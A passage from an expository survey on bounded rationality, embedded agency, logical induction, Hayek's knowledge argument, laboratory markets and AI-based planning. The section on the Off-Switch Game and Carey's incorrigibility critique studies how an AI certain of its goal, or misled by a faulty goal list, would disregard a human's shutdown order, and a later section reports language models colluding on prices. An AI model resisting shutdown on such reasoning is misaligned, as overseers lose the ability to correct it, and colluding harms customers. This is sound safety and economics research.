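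They also let the agent value whole histories by any utility function that meets a continuity condition, instead of summing external rewards. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/*t* on day *t*, it always does better to wait one more day before claiming it.

### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same materials, so she can think about and alter herself, and there may be copies of her elsewhere.

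Since Emmy is smaller than her world, she cannot store a full description of it, and her model will be misspecified. Even then, if an agent starts by giving a hypothesis a probability of 1/1000, the probability it assigns to all its later observations together is never less than a thousandth of their probability under that hypothesis. Its predictions are therefore never much worse in total than those of any hypothesis on its list. But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of averages may be badly wrong. The known results about how well AIXI acts, rather than how well it predicts, all assume that the true world is on the list.

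That assumption fails when one AIXI meets another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could at least approximate in a certain way, and that a computer cannot approximate AIXI itself in that way. AIXI therefore assigns zero probability to a world that contains another AIXI.

Emmy also has trouble with the idea of choosing. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, wants only money, and knows its own program. The program searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. This looks foolproof, but Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent takes the $5 if it searches long enough. The argument concerns the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing":

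1. Suppose that this statement has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of the statement is then true. So is the second, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this much.
4. By a result called Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then one can prove the statement.
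5. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Calculating with probabilities does not help an agent that already knows what it will do. An agent certain that it won't take the $10 has to divide by zero, the probability of taking it, to work out what the $10 would bring. AIXI avoids this problem only because its formula treats AIXI's actions as free inputs.

Demski and Garrabrant object that Emmy's problems differ in kind from Alexei's, so an approximation to AIXI would not solve them. They do not object to AIXI being too slow to run, and they compare themselves to a computer scientist who studies an impractical model to understand practical ones. One attempt to place an agent inside its world, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, relies on an ideal designer who chooses the agent, much as bounded optimality relies on a designer who chooses the program. This brings back the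 outside view in another form.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further, giving a version of AIXI access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what its other users will do. When giving a definite answer would make that answer wrong, as in predicting a rock-paper-scissors player who can see the prediction, the oracle answers at random. These agents can include one another in their lists of possible worlds. In an earlier paper, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this an excellent approach but say its serious limitation is that the agents still have unlimited computing power.

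Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct fix, in which AIXI predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They proved that such an agent can fail to learn even a world where each result repeats the agent's last action. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, but they do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

### Betting on mathematics

The vendor with the notebook of barometer readings had all the evidence but had not done the count. Probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability forbid giving a claim a lower probability than something it follows from. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect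 reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

They replaced those laws with a weaker requirement, which they described in terms of a stock market:

1. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share.
2. Each day, a theorem-proving program adds to a growing stock of proved sentences.
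3. Traders are programs that read the day's prices and place orders.
4. The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, so at any time it has a range of possible values, one for each combination of truths that the proofs so far still allow. A trader exploits the market if the top of this range grows without limit while the bottom never falls below some fixed loss.

A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. "Efficiently computable" means, roughly, that the time the trader needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. To count as exploiting the prices, a trader must also keep its losses within a fixed limit. This rules out gamblers who double their stake after every loss, since their debts can grow without limit before they win.

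Suppose the reasoner prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large *n*. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that sells one share in each such sentence gains about 20 cents a share on average. By spacing out its sales to avoid having too many unsettled shares at once, it can gain without limit at bounded risk. A logical inductor must therefore move the price towards 10 cents, long before it can compute the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation, uses a similar argument to show that every price converges. If the price of some share kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 for ever.

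Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can meet the requirement. Their algorithm adds one trader each day from a list of all the efficient traders and limits how much each can lose. It then pools their orders and searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. For example, if the pooled orders would buy a share at 30 cents, the algorithm can raise the price until they would no longer buy or the price reaches $1, where a buyer cannot gain.

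Many good properties follow from this requirement. In the limit the prices obey the laws of probability, and the reasoner never becomes certain of a sentence that has no proof. It also learns to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without paradox. The requirement relaxes the one behind coherence arguments, which only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet, because anyone who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can arrange bets that bring the reasoner a sure loss.

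Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and gives poor guarantees about how soon most of its good properties will hold. The vendor who has one evening to spend on the notebook has no guarantee that they will hold by the end of that evening. A logical inductor also doesn't decide what to think about next or make any other decisions.

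### From prices to choices

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023) extended the approach to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and consults many hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a specific reward for taking it. The agent must not keep overestimating its rewards. It must also keep testing any efficiently computable hypothesis that repeatedly promises more than the agent expects, unless the hypothesis's record shows that its promises are false.

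They show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, if it can afford to. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money whenever it wins, and eventually can't outbid the others. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance from time to time, so that one with a run of bad luck can bid again.

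Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 0.45 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if a remote digit of π is even. If a hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.9, it wins the first auctions but loses 0.4 each time on average and runs out of money. A hypothesis that promises 0.5 for the bet breaks even and still outbids one that recommends the certain 0.45. The agent therefore comes to value the bet at 0.5, even though it cannot compute the digit.

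This method also avoids the mistake with the two banknotes, provided that the choice comes up repeatedly. A hypothesis that promises 10 for taking the $10 note outbids one that promises 5 for taking the $5 note, and when the agent tries it, the agent receives 10. The agent learns what the $10 note is worth by taking it, and doesn't have to reason about an action it knows it won't take. However, it has to act on hypotheses before it knows whether they are any good. That is harmless with banknotes, but some mistakes end the series of decisions, leaving the agent no later rounds in which to use what it learned. Lattimore's exploring variant of AIXI has the same weakness.

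### Rules that bid for control

In the 1990s, Eric Baum built a learning program around auctions and named it the Hayek machine. It contains many simple rules, each with a condition, an action, a bid and some money. At each step, the rules whose conditions fit the situation bid for control of the machine. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, takes its action, and receives any reward that follows, plus the next winner's bid.

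Suppose that finishing a task brings a reward of 100. A rule that can make the last move profits if it buys control for 95. It is then worth paying up to 95 for a chance to set up the last move, and so on back to the start. A rule that makes an early move doesn't need to represent the finished task, just as the can maker doesn't need to know about the flooded mine. Rich rules can also create new ones, which are copies, altered copies or random inventions. The parent gives the new rule some starting money and receives a share of its profits. Every rule pays a tax on the computing time it uses.

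Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that a version of this machine solved puzzles in which a program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks. Five rules were enough for stacks of any height. In 2001, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, reported what happened when they rebuilt the machine:

| Test | Result |
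|---|---|
| Start with Baum and Durdanovic's five rules and allow no new ones | Stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts, 30 within 1,000 |
| Start with the five rules and let them create copies | Much slower progress |
| Start without the five rules | Usually stuck after stacks of 5 |
| Find food in a small maze, with one bit of memory | Solved after about 1,000 attempts |

In the maze, two places looked the same but required opposite moves. The machine learned to set its memory bit to a different value on the way to each. The number of rules rose to a thousand or more before falling to eight, and the bids of those eight settled at 100, the value of the reward.

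Kwee and colleagues had changed several details, including how the reward depended on the size of the stack, so the failure with the blocks does not cleanly refute Baum and Durdanovic. But they found the original hard to reproduce, and wrote that keeping the machine stable "still seems to remain an art". They thought the copies slowed it down because newcomers always won the auctions and so displaced rules that had been working well together.

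### How far the likeness to Hayek goes

Much of Hayek's 1945 argument applies to these systems. No trader in a logical inductor covers all of mathematics, but a trader that detects one pattern can move the prices that depend on it. Similarly, the price of control in Baum's machine indicates whether a rule's move is useful, but not why.

These models reproduce much less of Hayek's 1968 argument. Garrabrant's algorithm works from a list of traders that is complete before trading begins. The list includes every fast strategy, even those no mathematician has thought of yet, and the only unknowns are when the algorithm will reach a given strategy and how long that strategy will take to grow rich. Oesterheld's agent uses a similar list. Hayek's case for competition depended on there being no such list. Knowledge in his market also comes from different places, whereas all the traders in a logical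 inductor see the same prices and proofs, and none of them can have local knowledge, such as when a certain machine stands idle.

A mathematical market also has an advantage over Hayek's, because proofs eventually settle many of the bets, whereas nobody ever learns the correct price of tin. But the guarantees hold only in the limit. A can maker has to decide this month whether to switch to lacquer, and the price may still be wrong whenever he needs to use it, even if it is certain to be right eventually.

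Baum's machine comes closer to Hayek's later idea, because it creates rules that nobody wrote down beforehand. It can write them only in the language Baum gave it, and they are not guaranteed to be any good. The disruption caused by the copies resembles Witt's point that newcomers can make existing plans fit together less well. The three systems suggest a trade-off. The two with guarantees get them by listing every candidate at the start, while the one that creates candidates as it runs sometimes gets stuck at five blocks.

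### Not knowing the goal

All these agents receive their rewards as numbers, so they know what counts as success, though they may be ignorant of the world or of mathematics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell (2016) dropped this assumption in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a machine's goal is to satisfy a certain person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

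Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who never makes a mistake would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The person's decision is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4 to the machine, in the same way that a weather forecast was worth 16 to the vendor. The machine leaves its off switch working because the person knows something it doesn't, so it needs no separate instruction to obey.

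People do make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. In general, if the machine gives probability *p* to the action being good, and *p* is at least one half, deferring pays only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. In other words, the person must be less likely to be wrong than the machine thinks it is itself.

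| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate below which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | none |

A machine that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a person, and does worse by deferring if the person can make mistakes. A machine that keeps learning what people want will also tend to become more certain, and so have less reason to defer. If it has learned correctly, this does no harm, because it ignores the off switch only when the person would be wrong to use it.

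Ryan Carey (2018) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that everything depends on the machine having learned correctly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the more general model in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to infer.) The machine treats an order to shut down as information about the person's goals, and its interpretation depends on which goals its designers listed as possible. Suppose they listed several goals with the same error in each, so that an action worth −10 appears to be worth +10. The machine is then in the bottom row of the table. When the person reaches for the switch, the machine can only conclude that the person is making a mistake, and more observation will not help, because the true goal is not on the list. A faulty list of goals is also one of the main reasons to have an off switch.

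The designers could reserve some probability for goals they had not thought of, much as the vendor could add a column for "something else". If they reserve 0.05, and assume that the action would be worth −10 under any such goal, the machine defers to people who are wrong less than one time in twenty. But the switch then depends on the 0.05, which the designers have no good way to choose. Carey argued for seeking machines that obey shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, carefully checked component works properly, rather than that the designers got the whole list of goals and probabilities right. He also found difficulties with the simple ways of building such a machine.

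## Does competition discover more than a computer could work out?

Hayek conceded in 1968 that people could get more out of their resources than a market does if a single computer held everything they know and could come to know. He and the defenders of planning therefore disagree mainly about what anyone could put into such a computer. If it already has every buyer's valuation and every seller's cost, it only has to match buyers with sellers. If people keep those figures private, someone has to collect them, and some people will have reason to lie. If the best product does not exist yet, there are no figures for it to collect. Experimenters have studied matching for sixty years but invention much less, and people on both sides have claimed more than the results support.

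### Markets in the laboratory

Edward Chamberlin ran an early market experiment in the 1940s in which students walked about and bargained in pairs. Prices varied widely, and the students missed many of the possible gains from trade. In 1962 Vernon Smith changed the design by making every offer public.

Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes Smith's first session, in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers could each trade one unit. Smith privately told each buyer what a unit was worth to them and each seller what a unit would cost them. They traded in a double auction, where buyers make bids, sellers make asks, and anyone can accept an offer at any time. Given the values and costs, the equilibrium was six units at a price of $2.00, but none of the traders knew that. In the first trading period they traded only five units, all for less than $2.00, starting with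 sales at $1.70 and $1.80. Over the next four periods, prices and quantities moved steadily closer to equilibrium. Other experimenters have since found the same with as few as three to five traders on each side.

Economists usually judge such a market by its efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total they could have made. Suppose two buyers value a unit at 100 and 50, and two sellers have costs of 40 and 90. The total gain is largest, at 60, when the first buyer trades with the first seller and the other two don't trade. If the second buyer trades with the first seller instead, they gain 10, the remaining pair gains another 10 by trading, and efficiency is 20/60, or a third. The price affects only how each pair divides its gain.

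In 1982 Smith gave the name "Hayek hypothesis" to the claim that a market's trading rules are enough to produce efficient results even if all traders keep their values and costs strictly private. His double auctions support it well. But, as Irwin and Yuengert point out, Hayek wrote about facts that no single mind can ever possess, and Smith had all the facts. A clerk with Smith's list of values and costs could have worked out the $2.00 price before the session began. The experiments therefore show that traders can do without the list, but not that a planner could never obtain one. Irwin and Yuengert add that Hayek expected people's preferences to change as markets develop, and a measure of efficiency based on fixed preferences can't account for that.

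### Traders with no intelligence

When Shyam Sunder taught a course on program trading in the late 1980s, his students asked him to enter a program of his own in their market. He and Dan Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. Each buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value, and each seller asked a random amount between its cost and $200. The programs had no memory and learned nothing. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug, because prices still settled close to the predicted range of $82 to $86 and efficiency was about 99 per cent, the same as when the students traded in person.

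In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. In their markets of six buyers and six sellers, when the trading programs could bid and ask anything from 0 to 200, even at a loss, efficiency averaged about 78 per cent across five markets. When Gode and Sunder ruled out loss-making offers, which they called imposing a budget constraint, average efficiency rose to about 99 per cent.

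The market with four traders shows how random offers can do so well. If no offer can exceed 100, a random bid from the buyer who values the good at 100 beats one from the buyer who values it at 50 three times in four. A random ask from the seller whose cost is 40 undercuts one from the seller whose cost is 90 eleven times in twelve. The auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask, so the people who should trade usually do, although none of them is aiming for that result. Sunder reports that in a simple model expected efficiency never falls below about 80 per cent, even with an unlimited number of traders who ought to stay out.

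This result suggests that a market does not need well-informed or rational traders. That fits Hayek's account of markets better than Kirzner's, which credits alert traders with the market's tendency towards equilibrium. But later work has shown that the random traders do less well than people in several respects.

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that when traders bid and ask at random, the average price can be far from equilibrium if supply and demand are not symmetrical, and that one can calculate the gap in advance. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer has a value of 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between sellers should bring the price down to 50. But random sellers ask between 50 and 100, so no sale is ever below 50, and the price agreed by a single random pair is 75 on average. Cliff and Bruten added a simple form of learning,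 and the new programs behaved much more like people.

Random traders' prices also vary too much from one sale to the next. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat compared typical trading periods and found that prices had a standard deviation of 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for traders in another program. Those traders use past offers and sales to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then pick the offer with the highest expected gain. Gjerstad and Shachat ask whether anyone would say that the price of wheat had converged if contracts sold for $624, $371 and $736 during the morning, and the last one of the day happened to sell near the equilibrium price.

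The high efficiency depends on an apparently minor rule. In Gode and Sunder's markets, each sale cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so traders who had made a poor offer got another random draw. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, rebuilt the market with 200 traders. With cancellation, average efficiency was 91 per cent. When offers stayed in place and each trader had only one chance, it was just under 50 per cent. A person would revise a bad offer without such a rule, but these programs improve theirs only if the rules make them draw again.

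Gjerstad and Shachat object mainly to the term "budget constraint". A market can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have. To stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them, its organisers would have to know each buyer's value and confiscate any cash above it. Losses are therefore prevented by the traders' own behaviour rather than by the market. This also matters for the dispute with the planners, because the programs have no intelligence but each is given its exact value or cost, which is the information a planner lacks.

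### When prices pool what people know

In 1988 Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested whether a market can combine facts that different traders hold. Their traders bought and sold a security whose payout depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, the experimenter had drawn. When the state was Z, half of the traders learned that it was not X, and the other half learned that it was not Y. No trader knew the state, but they could have worked it out by pooling what they knew.

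Suppose the security pays 10 in X, 40 in Y and 100 in Z, and all three states are equally likely. Traders who have ruled out X expect 70 on average, and those who have ruled out Y expect 55. Together they know the state is Z, so the correct price is 100, but averaging their opinions would give a price between 55 and 70. When the security paid every trader the same amount, prices moved towards the value implied by the pooled information. They generally failed to do so when the payout differed from trader to trader, because a high bid could then reflect either good news or a larger payout to the bidder. When Plott and Sunder introduced a separate security for each state, prices again moved towards the value implied by the pooled information. Whether a market pools information therefore depends on which securities people can trade and how much they know about each other's reasons for trading.

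One striking case outside the laboratory followed the break-up of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. That day, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, fell by about 12 per cent, while shares in the other three main contractors fell by about 3 per cent. Months later, an official commission blamed Thiokol's seals. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied the episode in 2003 and could not find out how the information had reached the market. But economists picked this example because the market was right, and one would need to know how often such sudden judgments are wrong.

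Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) compares prices in Kerala's fish markets before and after mobile phones arrived. Without phones, fishermen chose where to land without knowing the prices elsewhere along the coast, so some threw away fish that buyers a few miles away wanted. Once they had phones, the variation in prices between markets fell from 60–70 per cent of the average to 15 per cent or less, and the waste, which had been 5 to 8 per cent of the catch, almost disappeared. Profits rose by 8 per cent and consumers paid 4 per cent less. The fishermen's problem was similar to that of Hayek's shipper with room on his steamer. But competition had existed on that coast all along, and prices could guide the fishermen's choice of market only once they had a way to learn them.

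Prices can also be wrong when traders already have the information they need to value an asset. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported on markets for an asset that paid a random dividend after each of 15 trading periods. In one design the dividend averaged 24 cents, so the asset was worth 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 at the start and $1.20 when five dividends remained. Every trader had these figures, but in most markets with inexperienced traders the price rose well above this value and then crashed. The bubbles shrank when the same people returned for further sessions.

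Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi argue in *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017) that such instability follows from Hayek's own account. If prices carry information, traders have good reason to try to read it, and when they buy because the price has risen, they push it up further. Economists have modelled similar behaviour, known as herding, as people choosing in turn between two options. Suppose each has a private hint that is right two times in three. If the first two people choose the same option, the third should follow them even against their own hint, and so should everyone after that. With probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, the first two hints are both wrong and everyone chooses the wrong option. A price that adjusts makes this less likely, because following the crowd becomes more expensive as the crowd grows. Bowles and colleagues accept Hayek's picture of the economy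 as a way of processing information, but deny that it supports the free-market policies he drew from it, since the same process can produce crises.

### Prices set by a planning board

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way for a socialist economy to find prices without markets for machines, materials and other producer goods. A planning board announces prices. People choose their jobs and purchases freely. Managers of state firms must use the cheapest method of production and expand output until one more unit would cost as much as its price. The board raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus.

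Suppose that at a price of *p* users want 220 − 5*p* tonnes of tin and mines offer 5*p* tonnes. At a price of 20, users want 120 tonnes and mines offer 100. If the board raises the price by 0.1 for each missing tonne, the price goes to 22, where both quantities are 110. The board can find this price without knowing either formula, but only if its steps are small enough. If it moves the price by 0.3 for each tonne of shortage or surplus, the price goes from 20 to 26, then to 14, then to 38, getting further from 22 each time. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed economies with only three goods in which this kind of adjustment makes prices cycle for ever without settling. Leonid Hurwicz pointed out in 1972, and Sunder also mentions, that people may gain by misreporting what they want at the announced prices.

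Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, quotes a passage in which Hayek admits that finding prices by solving equations is not logically contradictory. In the next sentence, Hayek wrote that anyone who took this for an answer had not seen the real nature of the problem. Lange left that sentence out, and believed that Hayek had already conceded the main point by treating the problem as a practical one.

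By the 1960s Lange thought computers had made the debate obsolete. "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer", he wrote, and the solution would come in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age.

Hayek had replied to Lange's original scheme in 1940. He expected the board to change its prices too slowly, and to set them for broad classes of goods, ignoring differences in quality, place and time. A modern computer could do much to meet that objection. He also objected to the rule about the cheapest method, because firms find out what the cheapest method is by competing. In the earlier example, every established firm makes an article for 100 and one outsider could make it for 50. If the established managers obey Lange's rules and honestly report costs of 100, the board will reach the wrong price however fast its computer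 is.

A defender of Lange could propose that the board finance trial plants, including plants run by outsiders. The board would then have to decide which outsiders to back, much like the office that licensed one baker out of five. But it could back all of them, and Hayek's reply doesn't show that it never would. His argument is much stronger against a board that only solves equations than against one that also pays for experiments.

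There is little direct historical evidence about planning by computer. Martinelli describes Cybersyn, a system that Salvador Allende's government started in Chile in 1972 to help run the national economy. It ended with the coup of 1973, and later schemes have not been put into practice.

### The limits on planners and markets alike

In *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006), Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal studied how much people must communicate before anyone can be sure of the best allocation. They assumed that people know their own valuations and report them honestly, and they put no limit on computing power. They proved that any procedure that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it, meaning prices at which all participants would choose what the allocation gives them. A planner therefore could not find the best allocation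 without also learning such prices, even if nobody paid them.

Often, however, one price for each item is not enough. Suppose a government is allocating two radio licences, one for the north and one for the south. One firm values the pair at 50 and a single licence at nothing. Another values either licence at 30 and has no use for a second. The first firm should get both. But each licence must cost at least 30 to keep the second firm from buying, so the pair costs at least 60 and the first firm won't buy it. The government can solve this by pricing the pair separately. If the pair costs 40 and either licence alone costs 35, the first firm buys the pair and the second buys nothing.

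With *L* different items there are 2^*L* − 1 possible bundles, which is just over a billion for 30 licences. Nisan and Segal proved that for unrestricted valuations the necessary communication grows exponentially with the number of items, even if the aim is only to guarantee a better result than selling all the licences as a single lot.

The theorem applies to every procedure, so it limits markets as well as planners. Both do much better when valuations have a simpler structure, for example when a rise in the price of one item never makes people want less of another. The theorem covers only matching, since it assumes that the items exist and that people know what they would pay for every bundle.

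Computing an equilibrium can be hard even for someone who already has all the data. Arrow and Debreu proved that equilibrium prices exist without giving a practical way to find them. Computer scientists now know fast methods for some economies, such as those in which each extra unit of a good is worth the same to a given person. But if people want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, the problem can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game. They know of no fast method for that and doubt one exists.

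This hardness limits markets as well as planners, though some people have taken it as an argument for markets. A market consists of people and machines that take time to act. If traders could always reach equilibrium quickly, a programmer could copy their procedure and compute the equilibrium quickly too. The computer scientist Kamal Jain has remarked that if a laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. Hayek could accept this, because he claimed only that traders move in the right direction. But a planner need not promise a perfect allocation either, and can settle for a good plan found in time, like Simon's travelling salesman.

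### Planning with artificial intelligence

Better computers and more data have revived the debate. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu called planning by AI an interesting thought experiment but only a superficial challenge to Hayek. One of his reasons is that Hayek was concerned with the creation of information as well as its use. Another is that more knowledge doesn't stop a planner from deliberately harming people. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible while five million people starved.

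Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, take the technical possibilities more seriously. Many production processes already report their output in real time, and phones record much about their owners' tastes, so they consider the problem of collecting information much reduced, though not solved. Errors can still spread from one industry to the next. For example, if each of ten stages in a supply chain bases its needs on the previous stage's figure and overstates them by 2 per cent, the last figure is about 22 per cent too high. Managers of firms make such mistakes too, but a central planner's mistakes affect everybody.

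Gmeiner and Harper acknowledge that markets are wasteful. They report that about 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American firms founded in 2012 were still in business after five years. They think markets have done better than central planning because losses close down unsuccessful firms quickly. An AI planner would need an equally reliable way to detect and end its failures. They also use China to test the older arguments. Chinese firms could sell output beyond the state's targets on a free market, and the economy grew fast although private property rights were weak. Gmeiner and Harper think this counts against Ludwig von Mises's argument that enterprise requires private ownership. It leaves Hayek's argument largely intact, because local managers made many of the decisions.

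In two other papers from 2023, Karras Lambert and Tate Fegley, and separately Steven Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel, reach the firmer conclusion that neither artificial intelligence nor any other advance in computing solves the problem of discovery. Economists who share this view often distinguish information, which somebody already has and a machine can collect, from knowledge that comes into existence only when people act in a particular situation. For example, nobody knows what commuters will pay for a new kind of loaf at the station until someone bakes it and puts a price on it. This is a good reason to think that no database is complete, but more argument would be needed to show that only competing private owners can make such discoveries.

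Martinelli tries to supply the missing reason. He distinguishes *reactive* agents, which work out how to reach a given goal, from *proactive* agents, which set new goals for themselves. Entrepreneurs are proactive, and he argues that neither AI systems nor public agencies can replace them, however powerful the technology. His conclusion depends on whether machines can set new goals for themselves, which conceptual analysis can't settle in advance. Suppose he is wrong and machines can start their own ventures. If each machine has its own budget, pursues its own ideas and shuts down when it runs out of money, the machines form an economy of competing entrepreneurs, and a planner who relied on them would have adopted Hayek's procedure.

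Acemoglu's deeper worry is that a few companies will come to control the information people use, so that a large share of humanity consults the same AI model. Suppose each of five bakers has one chance in five of thinking of the loaf that customers want. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If all five ask the same model and get the same answer, the chance is only 20 per cent. The bakers would still compete, but together they would discover little more than one could alone. Acemoglu concludes that keeping information decentralised may require regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

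### Markets of language models

Researchers have begun to let language models trade with each other, which makes some of these questions easier to test. In 2025, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. Some agents shop for customers, and others represent competing businesses. The agents search for one another, exchange messages, and make proposals and payments.

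The best models came close to the highest total benefit the customers could have obtained, but only when the search system showed them the right businesses. Results became sharply worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Stigler's buyer would spend more than twice as much by taking the first quote as by using a sensible cut-off. If buyers reward speed, businesses will compete to be fast, and a baker with a better loaf can't find out that it is better. Designers can't assume that competition between agents rewards what customers want, though newer models may well compare offers more carefully.

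Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues put language models into asset markets like those in which Smith had seen bubbles. They reported in 2025 that the models mostly traded near the value of the remaining dividends, and that any bubbles were mild. The models did better than inexperienced people, but the experiment is famous and their training data may have included descriptions of it. Traders in these markets also have nothing to discover except the asset's value, which they can calculate at the start.

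In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models setting prices for rival sellers soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Customers paid prices closer to a monopolist's, even though an outsider counting sellers would have thought the market was competitive.

All these experimenters, like Smith, decided beforehand what the goods were and what they were worth. They have learned a lot about how well AI agents match buyers with sellers, but almost nothing about whether markets of such agents would come up with products that a single planner using the same models would miss.

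### What would settle it

Gmeiner and Harper propose a test modelled on the Turing test, in which an AI system counts as able to plan an economy if its results are indistinguishable from those of an unplanned one. They admit that a fully planned economy has no unplanned counterpart to compare it with. Researchers could get round this by running planned and unplanned arrangements side by side on a smaller scale.

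Researchers could recruit many groups and give each the same money, materials, time and AI models to develop products for real customers. In half of the groups, a director with an AI planner would decide which ideas to fund, and could pay for several trials at once. In the other half, members would have their own budgets, compete for customers and keep their profits. Nobody, including the researchers, would know beforehand which products would succeed, so the experiment would avoid Hayek's objection to experiments in which the observer already knows what competition is supposed to find. At the end, outside buyers would spend their own money, and the score would be the value they gained minus all the costs of production and failed attempts.

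A single comparison would not settle the question, because either side could blame the result on a weak computer or a badly run market. The researchers would have to vary the power of the AI models and the size of the groups. If the competing groups' lead shrank towards zero as the models improved, and the planned groups kept up even when hundreds of people each knew something different, then competition would have been making up for a shortage of computing power, as Lange believed. Hayek's argument from ignorance would have failed, though Acemoglu's objection to concentrated power would still apply. If the lead stayed the same or grew, even though the planners had better and better models and could run as many trials as their resources allowed, Hayek would be right that the planners' problem was never mainly one of calculation.

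## Should capable artificial agents be modelled as perfect optimisers?

AI models are mostly tools in the dispute between Hayek and the planners, but a second dispute concerns AI systems that act for themselves. Researchers cannot yet observe very capable systems, so many have adopted the economists' model of a rational agent to predict how such systems will behave. They expect a capable enough machine to act much like a perfect optimiser, whatever its goal and whoever builds it. Their main reason is the coherence argument that an agent can be led into sure losses if it does not maximise some expected utility.

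### The argument from sure losses

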